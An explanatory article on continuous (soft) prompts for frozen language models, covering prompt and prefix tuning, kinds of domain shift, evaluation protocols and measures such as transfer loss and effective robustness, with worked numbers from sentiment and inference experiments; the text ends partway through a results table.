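# How continuous prompts for frozen language models transfer to unseen domains, and why accuracy can fall

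## What is a continuous prompt, and what is an unseen domain?

A continuous prompt, or soft prompt, is a short sequence of trained vectors that a language model receives together with its input. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the model's pretrained weights unchanged, so the model is called frozen. The technique dates from about 2021 and trains far fewer values than full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights for each new task. Domain generalisation concerns how well a prompt works on a domain that was not in its training data. For example, when a prompt trained on film reviews is used on camera reviews, its accuracy may differ considerably.

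Researchers still use continuous (soft) prompts. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) places a soft prompt in front of a frozen model during reinforcement learning for reasoning, and *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) fits one to three learned tokens per domain to frozen models that process images and text. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of adaptation methods, lists robustness to domain transfer as a strength of soft prompts, based on *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* by Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021).

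### Tokens, attention and label words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a fixed-length vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. In each layer, an attention step updates every position using information from the others. Each position has a query, a key and a value, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much the other's value contributes to the update. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next or, in masked models such as RoBERTa, of filling a gap in the text.

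Classification can take the form of filling that gap. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, give the example of a review, "Amazing movie!", followed by "This movie is" and a gap. If "good" is more probable there than "bad", the review counts as positive. "Good" and "bad" are the label words, and "This movie is" is a text prompt. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, use the term verbalizer for the function *v* that assigns a word to each class. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) gives the formula that turns word probabilities into class probabilities. With *q*(*w*) for the probability of word *w* in the gap, it reads

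$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(v(y))}{\sum_{y'} q(v(y'))}$$

If "good" has probability 0.06 and "bad" 0.02, the classes get 0.75 and 0.25, although the model puts 92% of its probability on other words. The choice of label words is part of the classifier. *Concentrate Attention* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how prompts transfer between domains, uses "positive" and "negative" for all three of its sentiment datasets. For natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it uses a different pair for each dataset: "Clearly" and "Yet", "Okay" and "Nonetheless", and "Rather" and "Alas".

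### Prompt tuning, step by step

A text prompt enters the model as the embeddings of its words. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes continuous prompts as removing this constraint, so their vectors need not match any word in the language. Prompt tuning, the version introduced by Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, trains these vectors only at the input layer. They tested it on T5, a family of models that take text in and produce text out.

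1. Create a matrix *P* with *p* rows, each as long as a token embedding. The rows can start as random numbers, as embeddings of common words, or as embeddings of the class names.
2. Embed the *n* tokens of a training example to get a matrix *X*, and stack the two into [*P*; *X*], which has *p* + *n* rows.
3. Run the frozen model on [*P*; *X*] and compute the cross-entropy loss, −log Pr(*Y* | [*P*; *X*]), where *Y* is the correct label word. The loss is near zero when the model gives *Y* a probability near one.
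4. Compute the gradient of the loss back through all the layers, and apply it to *P* alone. In its simplest form the update is *P* ← *P* − η ∂*L*/∂*P*, with *L* the loss and η the learning rate.

Lester and colleagues repeated this for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step, and kept the version of *P* that scored best on held-out development data. That *P* then precedes every input unchanged, so any adjustment to a new kind of text has to come from how the frozen layers combine the prompt with that text. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) describes the training as slow to converge and strongly dependent on the starting values and the learning rate.

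Prompt tuning is appealing because each task needs few trained numbers. The largest T5 model, T5-XXL, has embeddings of width 4,096, so a prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trained numbers, while the model's roughly 11 billion weights stay frozen. Full fine-tuning would instead require a separate copy of all 11 billion weights for each task. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning with T5-XXL but did worse with smaller T5 models.

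### Prefix tuning and P-tuning v2

Prefix tuning came slightly earlier and intervenes more deeply. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, reserve some positions in front of the input and train the keys and values at those positions directly, in every layer. Writing *h*ᵢ for the activations at position *i* across all layers, they set

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

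The frozen model LM, with weights φ, computes the activations of an ordinary token *z*ᵢ from that token and everything before it. At prefix positions, the trained matrix supplies the activations instead. Li and Liang found that training this matrix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix through a feedforward network, which they discarded after training. They also tested training vectors only at the embedding layer, which is close to prompt tuning. On a task of describing restaurants from a table of facts, the best BLEU score for this version was 62.2, against 69.7 for the full prefix. BLEU measures overlap with human-written descriptions.

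P-tuning v2 applies the same idea to language understanding, and Liu and colleagues say it is not conceptually new. Apart from details of optimisation, the main change is at the output, where a small, newly trained classifier replaces the label words. This made little difference when training data were plentiful. On SST-2, a film-review sentiment dataset, accuracy was 96.3% with the classifier and 95.8% with label words. Adding prompts at deeper layers mattered far more. With RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 62.3% with prompts only at the input layer, 84.8% with P-tuning v2 and 86.9% with full fine-tuning.

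Lester and colleagues point out that a prefix is identical for every input, whereas the layers above an input-level prompt can change its representation depending on the text that follows. This holds only where prompt positions can attend to the text, as in RoBERTa or the encoder of T5. In a model whose positions attend only to earlier ones, the text cannot affect a prompt placed before it. The prompt is then equivalent to a prefix made of the keys and values that the frozen model computes from it, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that the model gives the same output with either one.

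A prompt that acts in every layer also has more trained numbers. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes a large model with 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 355 million weights. On this model, Li, Liu and colleagues trained five vectors for prompt tuning and ten positions for prefix tuning, where each position has one key and one value per layer.

| Method and model | What training adjusts | Trained numbers | Relative to model size |
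|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, T5-XXL | 5 input vectors | 20,480 | 0.00018% |
| Prompt tuning, T5-XXL | 100 input vectors | 409,600 | 0.0037% |
| Prompt tuning, RoBERTa-large | 5 input vectors | 5,120 | 0.0014% |
| Prefix tuning, RoBERTa-large | 10 positions × 24 layers × 2 | 491,520 | 0.14% |

The prefix in that study therefore has 96 times as many trained parameters as the prompt, so any difference in how the two transfer may be due as much to capacity as to depth.

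The original prefix tuning has performed worse than LoRA, a method that adds small trained matrices to the frozen weights, on recent large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) attributes this to the prefix being confined within the attention computation. Its revised version of prefix tuning moves the prefix into a separate small module and matches or beats LoRA on instruction following and mathematical reasoning.

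### Domains and the ways they differ

In ordinary usage a domain is a topic or a style, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) concedes that the field has no precise definition. Work on generalisation needs something firmer. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, identify a domain with a joint distribution over inputs *x* and labels *y*: which texts occur, and which labels go with them. The domains that supply training data are source domains, and the one reserved for testing is the target domain. A joint distribution factors in two ways,

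$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

and the factors give names to three kinds of shift. The names here follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), but not *p*(*y* | *x*). For example, a prompt trained on film reviews might be applied to reviews of kitchen appliances. The new reviews mention leaks and warranties rather than plots and casts, but a given text would have the same label in either domain.

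**Label shift** changes the class proportions, *p*(*y*), but not the distribution of texts within each class. It can change the best guess for a borderline text. Suppose half the training reviews are positive, but four in five on a shopping site are, and the remark "It does the job" is twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. With balanced classes, the remark is negative with probability two thirds. On the shopping site, the odds of positive to negative are 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or 2 to 1, so the best guess becomes positive, with probability two thirds.

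**Concept shift** is a change in the correct label for the same text. In an example from *Sentiment Analysis* (2013), "go read the book" is positive in a book review but negative in a film review. Similarly, "it doesn't run" is negative about software but positive about mascara. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the second example but calls it "label shift", a term that in most other work means a change in class proportions.

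A better-known example, from *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2020), contrasts an unpredictable plot, which is good, with unpredictable steering, which is bad. The word's polarity changes, but each sentence has the same correct label wherever it appears, so a classifier that takes the whole sentence into account can get both right. By contrast, no classifier given "Go read the book" can be right in both domains unless the input also indicates the domain.

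Real pairs of datasets usually combine these shifts. Lester and colleagues transferred prompts between two datasets of possible paraphrase pairs, one of questions from the website Quora and one of sentences from news articles. Besides the difference in text, 36.9% of the Quora training pairs are duplicates, while 67.4% of the news pairs are equivalent.

A result from learning theory shows why the kind of shift matters. For two-class problems, Wang and colleagues restate a bound due to Ben-David and others on the target error of a classifier *h*:

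$$\epsilon^t(h) \le \epsilon^s(h) + d(P_X^s, P_X^t) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error on the source. The second measures how far apart the two input distributions are, relative to the family of classifiers. The last, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves on the two domains. Under concept shift λ can be large, and then even perfect accuracy on the source guarantees little about accuracy on the target. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the target error, and a prompt's actual error may be much lower.

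### Generalisation, adaptation and new tasks

Domain adaptation methods can use some data from the target domain during training. *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models* (Guo and Yu, 2022) calls adaptation supervised when those data include labels and unsupervised when they do not; the unsupervised form often assumes plenty of unlabelled text. Domain generalisation allows no target data, "using only source data for model learning" (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Domain Generalization*). If camera reviews are the target domain, a method that aligns film reviews with unlabelled camera reviews during training is therefore doing adaptation, and a fair comparison with generalisation methods has to account for its access to target data.

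A new domain is also different from a new task, because the question about the text stays the same. A new task changes the question and often the set of answers. For example, an abusive sentence may be labelled negative for sentiment but positive for toxicity. If a sentiment prompt fails to detect toxicity, this does not show poor generalisation across domains, because the prompt's training never specified that task.

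Li and colleagues write the aims of ordinary prompt training and of domain generalisation as two objectives. Let *z* be the prompt, *z* ⊕ *x* the prompt joined to an input, and *r* a score for the model's prediction, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For a known domain 𝒟, the best prompt is

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,r(y,\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(z\oplus x))\,\big]$$

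and for a set 𝒢 of unknown domains it is

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\in\mathcal{G}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,r(y,\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(z\oplus x))\,\big]\Big]$$

With that choice of *r*, the first expression maximises expected accuracy on one domain, and a labelled sample from that domain is enough to estimate it. The second maximises the average of such accuracies over domains that are not sampled in training. An average can also obscure low accuracy on one domain, since a prompt that scores 95% on one domain and 55% on another has the same average as one that scores 75% on both.

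In practice, training raises the probability of the correct label on source data, so some assumption must connect the source domains to 𝒢. One line of theory that Wang and colleagues review assumes that source and target domains are random draws from a single distribution over domains. The guarantee then depends on the number of source domains as well as the number of examples, and it generally weakens if the same total number of examples all come from one domain. Li and colleagues trained each prompt on 32 examples from each of two source domains, so the average over domains in those experiments uses two draws.

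## How is accuracy on an unseen domain measured?

To test a prompt on an unseen domain, researchers train it on data from other domains for the same task, then measure its accuracy on one labelled dataset they kept out of training. Protocols differ mainly in how many domains the training data comes from and how much the held-out text differs from that data.

### Train-and-test protocols

In the simplest protocol, a researcher trains a prompt on one source dataset and tests it on one target dataset. Li and colleagues used this design in their pilot experiments. Their target was MR, a set of film reviews, and their source was either CR, a set of product reviews, or SST-2, another set of film reviews. The design needs only two datasets, but the result depends heavily on the pair, since moving from SST-2 to MR changes the dataset but hardly changes the subject.

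Leave-one-domain-out testing takes a dataset already divided into domains, trains on all but one, and tests on the one left out. With Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, this means four runs, each training on three categories and testing on the fourth. In *Learning Beyond Domains*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to these categories and to five genres of MNLI, an inference dataset. They ran each test three times and reported macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes.

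One method averaged 81.7% on held-out MNLI genres but only 62.0% on SNLI, a separately built inference dataset. In sentiment classification, it scored 92.0% both on held-out Amazon categories and on SST-2, a separate dataset. The method trained all the weights of RoBERTa-base, so these scores are not evidence about frozen models, but they do show that a new genre within one dataset can be a much easier test than a new dataset.

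For their main experiments, Li and colleagues combined several sources with very little data. They took three datasets for each task and followed these steps:

1. Make one dataset the target and the other two the sources.
2. Draw 32 labelled examples at random from each source, which gives 64 training examples, and balance the classes.
3. Draw a validation set of 64 examples from the sources in the same way.
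4. Train the prompt, using only these source examples.
5. Score it on the target's test set, which has between about 700 examples (WNLI) and 5,400 (QNLI).
6. Repeat everything with ten random seeds and average the scores.

Each dataset serves in turn as the target. Validation scores are noisy because the samples are small. With 64 validation examples, each example changes accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. If a prompt's true accuracy is 65%, the standard error of its score is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 64), or about 6 points, so validation can barely distinguish two prompts that differ by 3 points. Averaging over seeds makes the final scores less noisy. For prompt tuning with CR as the target, the paper gives a spread of 3.82 points beside the mean. If that is the standard deviation across the ten seeds, the standard error of the mean is about 1.2 points.

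### The usual datasets

| Task | Dataset | Text | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Film reviews | 2 (positive, negative) |
| Sentiment | MR | Film reviews | 2 |
| Sentiment | CR | Product reviews | 2 |
| Sentiment | Amazon | Reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods | 2 |
| Inference | MNLI | Fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine, telephone calls, travel guides | 3 (entailment, neutral, contradiction) |
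| Inference | SNLI | Image captions | 3 |
| Inference | QNLI | Wikipedia | 2 |
| Inference | RTE | News | 2 |
| Inference | WNLI | Fiction books | 2 |
| Question answering | MRQA | News, Wikipedia, textbooks, medical articles, search results and others | None; the answer is usually a stretch of the text |

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) adapted models to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested them on 15 other datasets. Eleven of these came from MRQA, a collection of question-answering datasets.

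The inference datasets differ in their text, in the question their labels answer, and sometimes in their number of classes. Testing a three-class prompt on a two-class dataset requires a rule for merging two of the classes. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) lists a chance level of 50% for MNLI, which implies a two-class version of the task. Scores from such a version are not comparable with three-class scores, where guessing gets about a third right.

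### Choosing a checkpoint without the target

Training produces many candidate prompts, because the vectors change at every step and the researcher may also try several learning rates or prompt lengths. In ordinary supervised learning, the researcher chooses among them using a validation set from the test distribution. In domain generalisation, the researcher cannot do this, because choosing a checkpoint by its score on the target domain uses target labels, just as training on that domain would.

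Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing, using nine training methods and seven image datasets:

- **Source validation** holds back part of each source domain and keeps the model that scores best on the pooled held-back data.
- **Cross-validation over domains** leaves out each source domain in turn, keeps the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and retrains on all the sources.
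- **Target validation** keeps the model that scores best on data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle method and do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

The choice of validation rule changed which method scored higher. Under source validation, ordinary training on the pooled sources averaged 67.0%, against 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to learn features on which one classifier is optimal in every source domain. Under target validation, the figures were 68.9% and 69.2%. Most of invariant risk minimisation's gain came from a single dataset of coloured digits, where its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2%. The order reversed even though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited target validation to 20 evaluations on the target per method and used the final checkpoint of every run. A researcher who also picks the best checkpoint on the target has far more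 chances to inflate the score.

Some of that inflation is luck, because among twenty equally good checkpoints, the one with the highest measured score is probably one whose errors happened to fall outside the test sample. Real swings in accuracy during training add to it. Boglioni and colleagues found that the accuracy of OPT models on other inference datasets swung widely and unpredictably during fine-tuning, while that of OLMo2, a newer family, did not. Someone who uses target labels to pick a peak reports an accuracy that a user without those labels has no way to reach.

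*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference between target-selected and source-selected accuracy as a measure of possible leakage. It recommends testing on several domains at once, because a single setting is less likely to fit several targets by chance than to fit one. Cross-validation over domains also keeps the target out of model selection, but it suits few-shot prompts poorly because, with two sources, each trial run trains on only one. In the image experiments, cross-validation lowered the average accuracy of ordinary training to 63.8%. Source validation is the common choice in work on language. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023), Calderon, Porat and colleagues set their hyperparameters this way before testing each model on every target.

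### What papers call a gap

Write *a*(S, T) for the accuracy on test data from T after training on S. Two different subtractions both go by the name of gap or drop:

$$\text{source-target drop} = a(S,S) - a(S,T)$$

$$\text{transfer loss} = a(T,T) - a(S,T)$$

The source-target drop takes one prompt and compares its accuracy on two test sets. The transfer loss takes one test set and compares two prompts, one of which had training data from the target. Calderon and colleagues, who call these the source drop and the target drop, point out that they are linked by an identity:

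$$a(S,S) - a(S,T) = \big[a(T,T) - a(S,T)\big] + \big[a(S,S) - a(T,T)\big]$$

The last bracket compares how well the method does on each domain when it trains there, so it is positive when the target is harder and doesn't measure transfer. In the paper's example, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others, a source-target drop of 15 for each. A model trained on the first target would have scored 80 there, so the transfer loss is 5. A model trained on the second would have scored only 70 there, so training on the source domain gave a score 5 points higher than training on the target itself.

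Calderon and colleagues measured source-target drop and transfer loss over more than 14,000 domain shifts, with 21 models from RoBERTa to GPT-4. For RoBERTa-large with full fine-tuning on MNLI genres, the largest drop was 4.8 points of F1 and the largest transfer loss was 2.9. On sentiment, the largest drop was 13.9 points and the largest loss was 19.8. The domain pair with the 19.8-point loss had a drop at least 5.9 points smaller, so a researcher who looked only at the drop would have underestimated the effect of the shift.

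Across the fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for about 83% of the variance in source-target drop for inference, but only 34% for sentiment. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since the difference is a component of the drop. Even so, a large drop between two inference datasets may reflect the datasets more than the prompt. If every domain serves equally often as source and as target, the difficulty terms cancel and the two averages are equal. The averages differ when a paper reports a few hand-picked targets, especially ones chosen to be hard.

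Computing the transfer loss requires labelled target data to train the reference prompt. Domain generalisation allows this because the reference prompt does not affect the prompt being tested, but a user with no labelled data from a new domain cannot compute the loss.

### Effective robustness and the trend on logit axes

A further complication is that methods with better accuracy on the source tend to have better accuracy on the target too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data, but with its head start one would have expected more. Effective robustness puts a number on this expectation. If β(*x*) is the target accuracy that is usual for models with source accuracy *x*,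 then

$$\text{effective robustness} = a(S,T) - \beta\big(a(S,S)\big)$$

To find β, researchers evaluate many ordinary models on both test sets, plot one point for each model, and fit a line. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard image classifiers. Awadalla and colleagues evaluated more than 350 question-answering models and fitted the line to the fully fine-tuned ones. They plotted the F1 score on SQuAD on the horizontal axis and the average F1 score on the other 15 datasets on the vertical axis. A typical fully fine-tuned model therefore has an effective robustness of about zero, and a prompt's effective robustness is positive if it does better on new domains than full fine-tuning would at the same SQuAD score.

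The line is straight only after a change of scale. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that the best fit comes from first applying the logit function, the logarithm of the odds of being right:

$$\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b$$

Linear regression gives *w* and *b*. On ordinary axes, an increase from 98% to 99% looks the same as one from 50% to 51%, although the first removes half of the remaining errors. The logit scale stretches the top of the range, so the first increase is more than 17 times as long as the second.

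The measures can give conflicting results, as in this invented example. Suppose that *w* = 1 and *b* = ln 0.6, so the trend predicts that the odds of a correct answer on the target are 0.6 times the odds on the source. Method A has 95% accuracy on the source, or odds of 19 to 1, so its predicted odds on the target are 11.4 to 1, or 91.9% accuracy. Method B has 80% accuracy on the source, or odds of 4 to 1, so its predicted odds on the target are 2.4 to 1, or 70.6% accuracy.

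| | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on source | 95 | 80 | A |
| Accuracy on target | 90 | 73 | A |
| Accuracy on target after training on target | 94 | 75 | A |
| Source-target drop | 5 | 7 | A |
| Transfer loss | 4 | 2 | B |
| Effective robustness | −1.9 | +2.4 | B |

A has the smaller drop, but models that start from 95% usually lose only about 3 points on this shift, while models that start from 80% lose more than 9. B therefore does better on effective robustness. It also does better on transfer loss, because training on the target domain would hardly have improved B's accuracy there. A is still the better choice for classifying reviews from the target domain, because its accuracy there is 17 points higher.

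Taori and colleagues found that image models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. Yet among the ResNet-50 models, a common type of image classifier, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in target accuracy between a model with the treatment and the same model without it, and ask for both numbers to be positive.

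The fitted line described one of Taori and colleagues' image shifts almost perfectly (*r*² = 1.00) and another less well (0.83). When the fit is loose, a model can sit a point or two above the line by chance. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) counts a gain only if it exceeds one standard deviation of the scatter around the line, measured on the logit scale, and relative robustness is also positive. One line may also be the wrong baseline for models with different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for image models trained on two different collections. By the same reasoning, a prompt trained on product reviews and one trained on film reviews may need different baselines, even if both are tested on the same target domain.

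### Rebuilding a published gap

Li and colleagues report an "average gap" of 6.66 points for plain prompt tuning on RoBERTa-large, which they describe as the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain performance. This description fits two possible subtractions, but the accuracies they report show which one they used.

| Average accuracy, plain prompt tuning | Trained on the target dataset | Trained on the two others | Difference |
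|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2, CR, MR) | 74.63 | 65.12 | 9.51 |
| Inference (WNLI, QNLI, RTE) | 50.69 | 46.90 | 3.80 |
| All six | 62.66 | 56.01 | 6.66 |

The figure is a transfer loss. It is not a source-target drop, because the calculation doesn't use each two-source prompt's accuracy on test data from its own sources. Effective robustness can't be calculated here, because the experiments compare ways of prompting and include no fully fine-tuned models from which to fit a trend.

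The loss on sentiment is two and a half times the loss on inference, but the inference prompts had little accuracy to lose, because 50.69% is roughly what guessing achieves with two classes. On QNLI, for example, prompts scored 49.7% when trained on the dataset itself and 49.8% when trained on the other two datasets. The smaller loss on inference therefore doesn't show that those prompts transfer better.

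A smaller gap also doesn't mean that a method is more accurate on new data. Prefix tuning's average gap, 6.93 points, is slightly larger than prompt tuning's, but its average accuracy on unseen datasets is 62.8%, nearly 7 points higher. Its gap is larger because it gains even more than prompt tuning does from training on the target.

The two-source prompts had 64 training examples, but the paper does not give the number for the reference prompts, which were trained on the target domain. If the two numbers differ, the 6.66-point difference reflects the amount of data as well as the change of domain, and the loss from transfer alone could be larger or smaller.

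### One target or several

Each of these measures applies to one pair of source and target, and success on one target is weak evidence of success on another. Boglioni and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with OPT and OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train the models on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, then tested them on seven other inference datasets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, reached 86.0% on MNLI but only 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs on which chance accuracy is 50%.

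They then tested whether a model that does unusually well on one unseen dataset also does unusually well on another. At many points during training, they predicted the score on each unseen dataset from the score on the source and recorded the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This is close to effective robustness, except that the trend is fitted to successive checkpoints of one model instead of to many models. If robustness were a general property, the residuals for different datasets would rise and fall together. They did for some pairs of datasets but moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. The pattern was no clearer in larger models.

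These models used trained LoRA weights rather than continuous prompts, and the tests covered only inference. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a prompt's score on one new dataset would be more reliable. A single source-target pair can show that a prompt fails somewhere, but showing that it generalises requires several targets, with each score reported beside the average.

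## How much accuracy is lost in sentiment and inference transfer?

When a continuous prompt trained on one sentiment dataset is used on another with the same classes, the measured change in accuracy ranges from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 20. Between inference datasets with the same number of classes, losses range from 0 to 11 points, but the smallest losses come from prompts that had hardly learned the task. Most of this evidence comes from two sets of experiments, one with 64 training examples per prompt and one with full training sets.

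### The pilot

Li and colleagues began with six prompts for RoBERTa-large, one for each combination of three methods (prompt tuning, text prompts found by reinforcement learning, and worked examples placed in the input) and two training sets (CR, the product reviews, and SST-2). On MR, the film reviews used as the target, accuracy fell by 8.49 points on average, with drops ranging from 2.61 to 18.64. The average covers all three methods, so it is not an estimate for continuous prompts alone. Li and colleagues used the wide range mainly to motivate their hypothesis about attention.

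The source labels in the pilot are also doubtful. The in-context prompt labelled CR contains the line "extraordinary debut from josh koury", which reads like a film review. The one labelled SST-2 includes a remark about a place with rockabilly music. If the labels are wrong, the pilot can't show whether product reviews are a worse source than film reviews.

### Losses on three sentiment datasets

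The table below shows the transfer loss for each target in the main experiments. Each cell gives the accuracy of a prompt trained on the target, then the accuracy of a prompt trained on the other two datasets, with the loss in brackets.

| Target | Sources | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (products) | SST-2, MR | 75.89 → 64.73 (11.16) | 77.37 → 65.91 (11.46) | 77.65 → 65.92 (11.73) |
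| MR (films) | SST-2, CR | 74.17 → 65.12 (9.05) | 82.65 → 75.51 (7.14) | 82.27 → 75.89 (6.38) |
| SST-2 (films) | MR, CR | 73.84 → 65.51 (8.33) | 87.39 → 83.25 (4.14) | 86.71 → 83.84 (2.87) |

All three methods lose the most accuracy on product reviews (CR), where both sources are film reviews. They lose less on film reviews, where one of the sources is also about films. The difference is clear for prefix tuning, which loses 7.3 points more on CR than on the film reviews in SST-2, with a standard error of about 1.4 if the published spreads are standard deviations over the ten seeds. For prompt tuning, the difference is 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.9, which could easily be chance.

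With prefix tuning, the error rate on CR reviews rises by half, from 22.6% to 34.1%. On SST-2, it rises by a third, from 12.6% to 16.8%.

Some of the variation in accuracy comes from the choice of starting vectors rather than the domain. Li and colleagues repeated prompt tuning for SST-2 with five ways of choosing these vectors. Accuracy on the target ranged from 62.0% with random vocabulary words to 67.3% with words from the task's data, a difference of 5.3 points, which is more than half the size of the 8.3-point loss.

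### SST-2 and MR share their sentences

SST-2 is built from the sentences in MR. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published MR, a collection of 10,662 sentences from film reviews, in 2005. Richard Socher and colleagues collected new annotations for the same sentences and released them in 2013 as the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. SST-2 is the two-class version of that dataset. A sentence in the MR test set can therefore also be in the SST-2 training set, and Li and colleagues do not mention removing such sentences when they describe their datasets.

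Training examples that reappear in the test set can't have changed these scores much, because the training samples were so small. Even if all 32 SST-2 examples also occur in MR, only about six would be in the MR test set, assuming it is a random 2,000 of the 10,662 sentences. Remembering all six could change accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

The overlap matters more for what the experiment tests. When MR or SST-2 is the target, half of the training examples come from the same pool of sentences as the test set, so the prompt is tested on a new dataset from a domain it was trained on. The losses on these two targets may come from training on fewer film examples than the target-trained prompt, from differences in annotation, or from the product reviews in the other half of the training data.

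CR is the only sentiment target whose domain is missing from the sources, and every method loses 11 to 12 points on it. Prefix tuning loses an average of 7.6 points across the three targets, which understates its loss on the unseen domain. But CR is a single dataset, and its larger loss may be due to something other than its subject.

### Small losses at the floor

The inference results from the same study look milder at first.

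| Target | Sources | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (fiction) | QNLI, RTE | 47.64 → 41.20 (6.44) | 55.88 → 50.26 (5.62) | 55.57 → 50.63 (4.94) |
| QNLI (Wikipedia) | WNLI, RTE | 49.71 → 49.83 (−0.12) | 60.27 → 51.88 (8.39) | 60.73 → 52.76 (7.97) |
| RTE (news) | WNLI, QNLI | 54.73 → 49.66 (5.07) | 54.82 → 50.02 (4.80) | 55.16 → 51.31 (3.85) |

With prompt tuning, both QNLI scores are 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy was already near its minimum, so training on other datasets could hardly lower it.

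One correction is to ask how much of the accuracy above guessing disappears. With *c* for the accuracy of guessing,

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{a(T,T) - a(S,T)}{a(T,T) - c}$$

Applied to the average accuracies, this changes the comparison between the tasks.

| Method | Task | Average loss in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | Sentiment | 7.6 | 23% |
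| Prefix tuning | Inference | 6.3 | 90% |
| P-tuning v2 | Sentiment | 7.0 | 22% |
| P-tuning v2 | Inference | 5.6 | 78% |

Accuracy falls by slightly fewer points in inference transfer than in sentiment transfer, but the drop in inference is almost all of the prompt's gain over guessing. The formula isn't useful for plain prompt tuning on inference, because the target-trained prompts average only 0.7 points above guessing, so the denominator is close to zero.

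On WNLI, prompt tuning does worse than guessing even after training on WNLI itself, so the 6.4-point loss is a difference between two prompts that both fail at the task. The two-source prompts scored 41.2%, and swapping their two answers would have raised that to 58.8%. A hand-written text prompt with no training scored a similar 41.7%, so the bias toward wrong answers may come from the frozen model or the label words.

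Prompts can be much more accurate than this on the same frozen model. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Understanding*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) report 93.4% on QNLI for prompt tuning with RoBERTa-large. They trained 100 vectors at a learning rate of 0.001, while Li and colleagues trained five vectors on a few dozen examples at one-fiftieth of that rate.

### Transfer with full training sets

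Su and colleagues trained a prompt on each of 13 datasets and tested it on the other 12 without further training. The results below are for RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large. Rows are source datasets, columns are target datasets, and bold figures are for prompts trained on the target.

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | Movie | Laptop | Restaurant | Tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | **90** | 86 | 82 | 45 | 60 | 32 |
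| SST-2 (films) | 74 | **94** | 71 | 66 | 74 | 46 |
| Movie (films) | 86 | 74 | **79** | 32 | 29 | 33 |
| Laptop | 80 | 87 | 69 | **77** | 79 | 53 |
| Restaurant | 68 | 86 | 67 | 72 | **81** | 57 |
| Tweet | 78 | 86 | 73 | 73 | 77 | **74** |

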